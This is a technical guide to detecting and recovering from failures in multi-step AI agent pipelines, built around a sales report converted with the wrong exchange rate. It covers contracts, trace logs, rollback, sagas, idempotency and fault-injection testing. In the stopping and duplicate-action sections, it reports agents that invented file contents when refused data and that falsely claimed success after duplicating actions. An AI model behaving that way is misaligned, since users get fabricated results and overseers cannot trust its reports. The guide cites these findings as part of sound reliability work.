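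| Assumption | Guarantee | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Broken | The step itself |
| Failed | Kept or broken | The earlier step or outside source that should have satisfied the assumption |
| Held | Kept | The specification, if the result is still wrong |

Step 5 assumed correct totals and percentages but didn't get them, so the search moves to step 4. Step 4's assumption of correct totals also failed, as did step 3's assumption of amounts at the closing rate. Step 2 had everything it assumed, including public exchange rates, but used the wrong rate, so it broke its guarantee.

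If the contract were the vaguer "convert all amounts to euros", it would need repair, because a rerun of step 2 could use the June rate again without violating it.

Programmers call this assignment of responsibility *blame*. In *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (2002), Robert Findler and Matthias Felleisen showed how to assign it in a harder case, where one part of a program hands another a function to call later. Since nobody can test every future call at the handoff, their method wraps the function in its contract and tests each call as it happens. As in Meyer's contracts, the caller is responsible for a bad argument and the supplier for a bad result.

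Agents hand over tools in the same way. If step 1 passes on an invoice lookup tool instead of the files themselves, the tool's errors will appear only when step 3 uses it. The error comes from step 1 if the tool returns the wrong invoice for a valid number, and from step 3 if it requests a number that doesn't exist. To tell these apart, the harness has to record which step supplied the tool and check both the request and the reply.

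### Recording a verdict with every step

The search goes faster if the harness has stored the verdicts. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, March 2026) proposes a log format for this called a *message-action trace*. Each entry records which agent acted, what it did, what came back, which sources its claims rest on, and which contracts the harness checked. The entry also gives the verdict, which lists the clauses that failed, how serious the failures are, and what the harness did about them.

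Some of the contracts cover a single step, and others cover the run so far. One of the latter requires the number of unfinished subtasks to fall at least once in every stretch of a chosen length. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner would have violated it early on.

The log records the first violation and what a developer needs to repeat the run, including the random seed and saved tool results. After a fix, the developer can replay the run to see whether the failure comes back. An exact replay also needs the model's original replies, because using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same replies.

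Paduraru and colleagues define the format and the measures but leave all experiments to later work, so nobody can yet say how often the first recorded violation is the true origin of a failure. That violation can't be the origin if the contract for the faulty step lacks the relevant clause. With the vague contract for step 2, for example, an error in that step would first be recorded as a violation at step 3.

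### Finding everything that relied on the wrong output

A *dependency record* lists what each result depends on. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Jon Doyle, 1979) describes a program that uses such records to store the reasons for each of its beliefs. When the program withdraws a belief, it also withdraws every belief left without a valid reason, and keeps the rest.

In the sales report, withdrawing the June exchange rate for third-quarter sales invalidates the outputs of steps 2 to 4 and the draft based on them. The collected files remain valid because they don't depend on any exchange rate. With a more detailed record, more of the work can be kept.

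| Result | Rests on | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collected files | The offices' filings | Keep |
| Chicago's second-quarter amounts | Chicago's file and the 30 June rate | Keep |
| Chicago's third-quarter amounts | Chicago's file and the wrong rate | Convert again |
| List of duplicate rows | Offices, invoice numbers and line numbers | Keep |
| Third-quarter totals for Chicago and the company | The wrong amounts | Add up again |
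| Growth of Lyon and Madrid | Amounts already in euros | Keep |
| Growth of Chicago and the company | The wrong totals | Calculate again |
| Draft | All the growth rates | Write again |

Two results that depend on the same error must not count as support for each other. The draft and a copy saved for next quarter may both list Chicago's sales as €11 million, but both figures come from step 2.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested this kind of repair on agents with a lasting memory. In 150 cases, they gave GPT-4o a failed run and the faulty memory that had caused the failure. Their method traced what had relied on that memory, kept anything with independent support, and redid the rest if the answer needed it. This gave correct answers in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% when a model judged what to repair. Wiping the whole memory gave correct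 answers in only 40.7%, because it also destroyed information the agent needed.

The repairs didn't always last. When the researchers reran the final request with the repaired memory, 26.6% of the recovered cases failed again. Redoing most of the run lowered this to 7.1% but took 24 model calls instead of about six. The test for independent support was also lenient. A plan that set both a destination and a budget passed if it cited one sound source, even if that source supported only the destination.

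Selective repair therefore makes most sense for work that takes a lot of compute, such as reading hundreds of Lyon's notes about refunds. Steps 2 to 4 take little compute, so the harness might as well rerun them completely.

A record of what supported each conclusion may not have to be complete to guide repairs. In controlled tests reported in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Lobie and Qin, 2026), records of what materially supported each conclusion covered only about half of the later items derived from a changed source, but included 95% to 100% of the items that had become wrong. Random records of the same size included about two-thirds of the wrong items. On public lookup tasks, though, nearly every derived item had become wrong, so selective repair could save little work.

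### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The failure is temporary, and repeating the request is safe | The exchange-rate service doesn't answer |
| Retry with a cleaned context | The model made a slip that could influence its next attempt | Step 5 misquotes a percentage |
| Restore a saved state | The error changed files that the harness can restore | Step 4 overwrites the merged table |
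| Replan | The plan or a contract is wrong | The plan specifies the rate at the start of the quarter |
| Compensate | The action had an effect that no restore can reach | The wrong report has gone out, so the agent sends a correction |
| Hand to a person | The same alarm returns, or nobody has settled what the rule means | Two company documents give different rates |
| Stop | No further attempt can succeed | Lyon refuses access to its sales file |

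Models don't reliably choose the right response to an ordinary error message. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models on tool errors. When the error was temporary and the right response was to repeat the request, five of the first six models repeated it at most 37% of the time. The harness can resend an unchanged request without involving the model.

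The researchers then built software that adds a note after a failed call, saying what failed and whether to retry, correct the request or stop. On one benchmark, this raised success on visible tool errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but on another it made no measurable difference. The software inferred the type of error from its wording and gave correct advice on only 29.8% of the first benchmark's visible errors. Guidance based on the exact type of fault raised success by a further 17 to 19 points, so when the cause of a tool failure is available to the harness, the harness should include it in the model's input.

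### What to leave in the context

A failed attempt can make the next one worse. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this by applying the formula pⁿ with two error rates per tool call, a lower one in a clean context and a higher one after a failure. Gumaan (2026) reports in *Feedback That Backfires* that the model fits results on a set of software problems when the higher rate is 7.1 times the lower. At that ratio, if the lower rate is 1%, a ten-call attempt succeeds 90% of the time in a clean context but 48% of the time after a failure.

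An agent can repeat a failed call whether the attempt stays in its context or is deleted. Gumaan tested six small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the context contained the failed call and its error message, the probability that a model would choose the same call from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Yet deleting the attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common as leaving it in, because deletion restored the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the harmful effect.

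Results for larger models partly disagree. In Woo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of errors that it couldn't fix. When the researchers removed the failed exchange and attached a note to the user's earlier request, it stopped after only 2%. When they kept the exchange and put the same note in a new message, it stopped every time. For models other than Llama, the two methods worked about equally well on average.

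Both studies support telling the model what failed and why. Whether to keep the original call depends on the model, so a designer can test with and without it on a few dozen planted errors.

### Restoring a saved state

In 1975 Brian Randell described the *recovery block*, a way for programs to recover from their own faults. The program saves its state, runs its main procedure and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and tries a different procedure, because the same one would probably fail again. If every alternative fails, the block reports failure to the larger block around it. For an agent, an alternative might be a reworded instruction, another model or ordinary code.

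*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much restoring an earlier state helps on 82 long engineering tasks. The GPT-5.4 agent could return to any earlier point. When it did, the harness restored its files and context and added a summary of what it had learned from the failed attempt.

| What the harness did | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Let the agent continue from where it was | 62.2% |
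| Restored files and context, and kept the lessons | 87.8% |
| Left the files as they were | 43.9% |
| Left the old context in place | 65.9% |
| Discarded the lessons | 51.2% |

Two of the partial restores were worse than no restore. If the harness restores the context but not the files, the agent's context reflects an earlier point while the files still contain its later changes.

In a separate test, the researchers started from 50 states in which an agent had repeatedly failed. Agents that continued from these states recovered in 8% of cases, while agents that could go back to an earlier state recovered in 30%. In this study, programs detected failures by checking every submission, and they described the first unmet requirement. The gain should be smaller in a chain with less reliable checks.

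Restarting from the beginning can also be a mistake. In one task, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files. An agent that continued from there couldn't recreate the files exactly. One that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost the repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. The agent that returned to just before it ran the tool kept the repairs and finished the task.

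In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) turn this into a procedure in which the agent returns to the latest saved state that does not contain the cause of the failure. In the sales report, that is the state after step 1 if the misreading of the rule began in step 2. On a set of simulated science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 completed 67.9% without a recovery method, 70.5% when it only kept lessons from its mistakes, 69.4% when it only went back to a saved state, and 76.8% when it did both. An older rollback method completed 53.5%, which was worse than using no recovery method. It went back about three times per task, while the new method did so about once, so frequent rollbacks don't indicate good recovery.

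Restoring a saved state also restores any mistake in it. If the agent misread the company's rule while planning the report, the state saved after step 1 contains the misreading, so the agent will use the June rate again. The harness has to correct the plan first and then check which finished outputs still meet the corrected contracts.

### Comparing the cost of starting over

A temporary failure interrupts work without making it wrong, so the designer can simply compare costs. Let S be the cost of the work before the failure, R the expected cost of recovery and p the chance that the result is then correct. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, calculate the cost per correct result as

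(S + R) / p

Researchers interrupted Qwen3 30B during tasks it normally completed and measured the energy it used. After early failures, restarting produced a correct result in 112 of 120 runs, while resuming with an error notice did so in 91 of 120. The next table covers a tool error late in the task.

| Response | Correct runs | Energy per run | Energy per correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the task | 28 of 30 | 1,711 joules | 1,833 joules |
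| Resume | 24 of 30 | 1,208 joules | 1,510 joules |
| Go back to the start of the interrupted turn | 27 of 30 | 1,295 joules | 1,439 joules |

Going back one turn used clearly less energy per correct run than restarting. Its lead over resuming could be chance.

Suppose a chain has six equal steps, and restarting after a failure succeeds 93% of the time while resuming succeeds 76%. If the failure comes after step 1, restarting takes 7 steps in total, or 7.5 per correct report, while resuming takes 6, or 7.9 per correct report. If it comes after step 4, restarting takes 10.8 steps per correct report and resuming still takes 7.9. These figures include only work. If a wrong report could reach the board, the designer should also count the harm it would do, which favors restarting because it succeeds more often.

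### Undoing actions outside the chain

Restoring an earlier state cannot recall an email that has already been sent. Databases have a similar problem when a long job saves some results before it finishes. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, a sequence of small transactions, each with a compensating transaction that reverses its effect. If the third transaction fails, the system compensates for the second and then the first.

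Compensating actions seldom restore the earlier state exactly. The company can send a corrected report, but the board has already read the wrong one and may have acted on it. If an agent has paid an invoice by mistake, it can request a refund, but the recipient may refuse.

Several systems apply sagas to agents. *SagaLLM* (2025) records the inputs, outputs and context of every operation and uses the dependencies between operations to order the compensating actions. It has a language model work out those actions, and *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model may invent them. *POLAR* (2026) objects that SagaLLM and similar systems let people examine the recovery path only after it has run. Both problems are smaller if the designer writes the compensating action into the contract next to the original action, where a person can review it in advance.

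Avoiding the need for compensation is better still. *Cordon* (2026) describes a harness that makes reversible changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole sequence. For the sales report, the email would stay in the outbox until the last check had passed.

### Actions that happen twice

Suppose the mail server sends the report to the board, but its confirmation never reaches the harness. The harness treats the step as failed and retries it, so the board gets two emails. If the step were paying an invoice, the retry would pay the supplier twice.

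Programmers normally prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice by attaching an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the server ignore a second copy. This works only if the retry carries the same key. An agent that goes back to an earlier state rewrites its request and may give it a new key.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that made transfers through a simulated bank, which used reference numbers to detect duplicates. In all ten trials, after being restored to a point before the transfer, the agent repeated it with a new reference number, so the bank accepted it. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an action will happen exactly once.

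Other kinds of mismatch after a restore are more common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,735 runs in five frameworks. Restores missed internal state that mattered to the task in 67% of runs, and repeated work took a different course in 68%. An outside effect went unrecorded in 2.3%, although few of the tasks had lasting outside effects.

Before retrying an action, the agent can check whether the first attempt went through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this greatly reduced duplicates while agents still completed most tasks. However, the check can miss a request that is still in transit. In Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), the strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of cases when an immediate check could reveal what had happened, but in 56% when the first request was still in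 transit. When the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%. Li also proves that checking alone can't rule out duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in transit.

Offering an idempotency key for every such action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Li's result and the bank experiment are consistent if a key works only when it is still available at the retry. The harness should therefore create the key itself, from facts that a restore can't change, such as "third-quarter board report, version 1". A corrected report needs "version 2" in its key, or the mail server would discard it as a duplicate. The harness should also keep its list of completed outside actions somewhere that restores don't touch. The agent's own account can't replace this list, because agents reported success in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action.

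### When to stop

The harness gives up on a step when it reaches the retry limit, but some failures call for stopping at once. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. With Qwen3-8B, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a result file anyway in 33%. With Qwen3-32B, it did each in 50% of runs. The agent had no data, so it must have invented the contents of those files. After the researchers added notes telling the agent to stop and explain, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no files. The sample is small, but the result is another reason to allow "not done" as a reply at every step.

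When the harness hands a problem to a person, it should include the broken contract clause, the evidence and a list of the results that relied on the bad output. Later steps stay on hold until the person answers. If the answer changes a rule, such as which exchange rate to use, the new rule should be added to the contract as well as applied to the current run.

### Testing recovery with planted faults

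*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that researchers often build rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well those mechanisms recover. It recommends *fault injection*, which means causing failures on purpose. Researchers would plant faults such as corrupted data, outdated facts and half-finished writes, then measure how often recovery succeeds, how much state it loses and what resources it uses.

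For the sales report, a designer could start with these tests on a copy of the system that can't reach the real board.

| Planted fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The exchange-rate service fails once | The harness repeats the request and changes nothing else |
| The June rate appears with a September label | The harness redoes steps 2 to 4 and keeps the collected files |
| Lyon refuses access to its file | The agent reports the refusal and invents no figures |
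| The harness crashes halfway through the merge | Neither the files nor the context keeps part of the abandoned merge |
| The mail server's confirmation disappears | The board receives one email |
| A check rejects a correct table | The figures are the same after recovery as before |

Paduraru and colleagues propose counting a fault as *contained* only if the harness detects it within a set number of steps, responds within another set number, and delivers a final result that meets every relevant contract. This keeps a quick but useless retry from counting as a success. A single success is weak evidence, since even thirty in a row show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%.

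Once the chain is in use, four counts show whether its checks and recovery still work.

| What to log | How to recognize it | What a high count suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | Someone finds a wrong output that a check accepted | The check lacks evidence, or the contract lacks a clause |
| False alarms | A rejected output turns out to be right | The contract or the check is too strict |
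| Repeated alarms | The same clause fails again after recovery | Recovery left the cause in place, often in the plan |
| Work lost | The harness discards or repeats finished steps | Saved states are too far apart, or the dependency records lack detail |

Missed errors are the hardest to count because the check doesn't flag them. A designer who plants faults knows how many there are, but on real reports someone has to examine a random sample of the outputs that passed.
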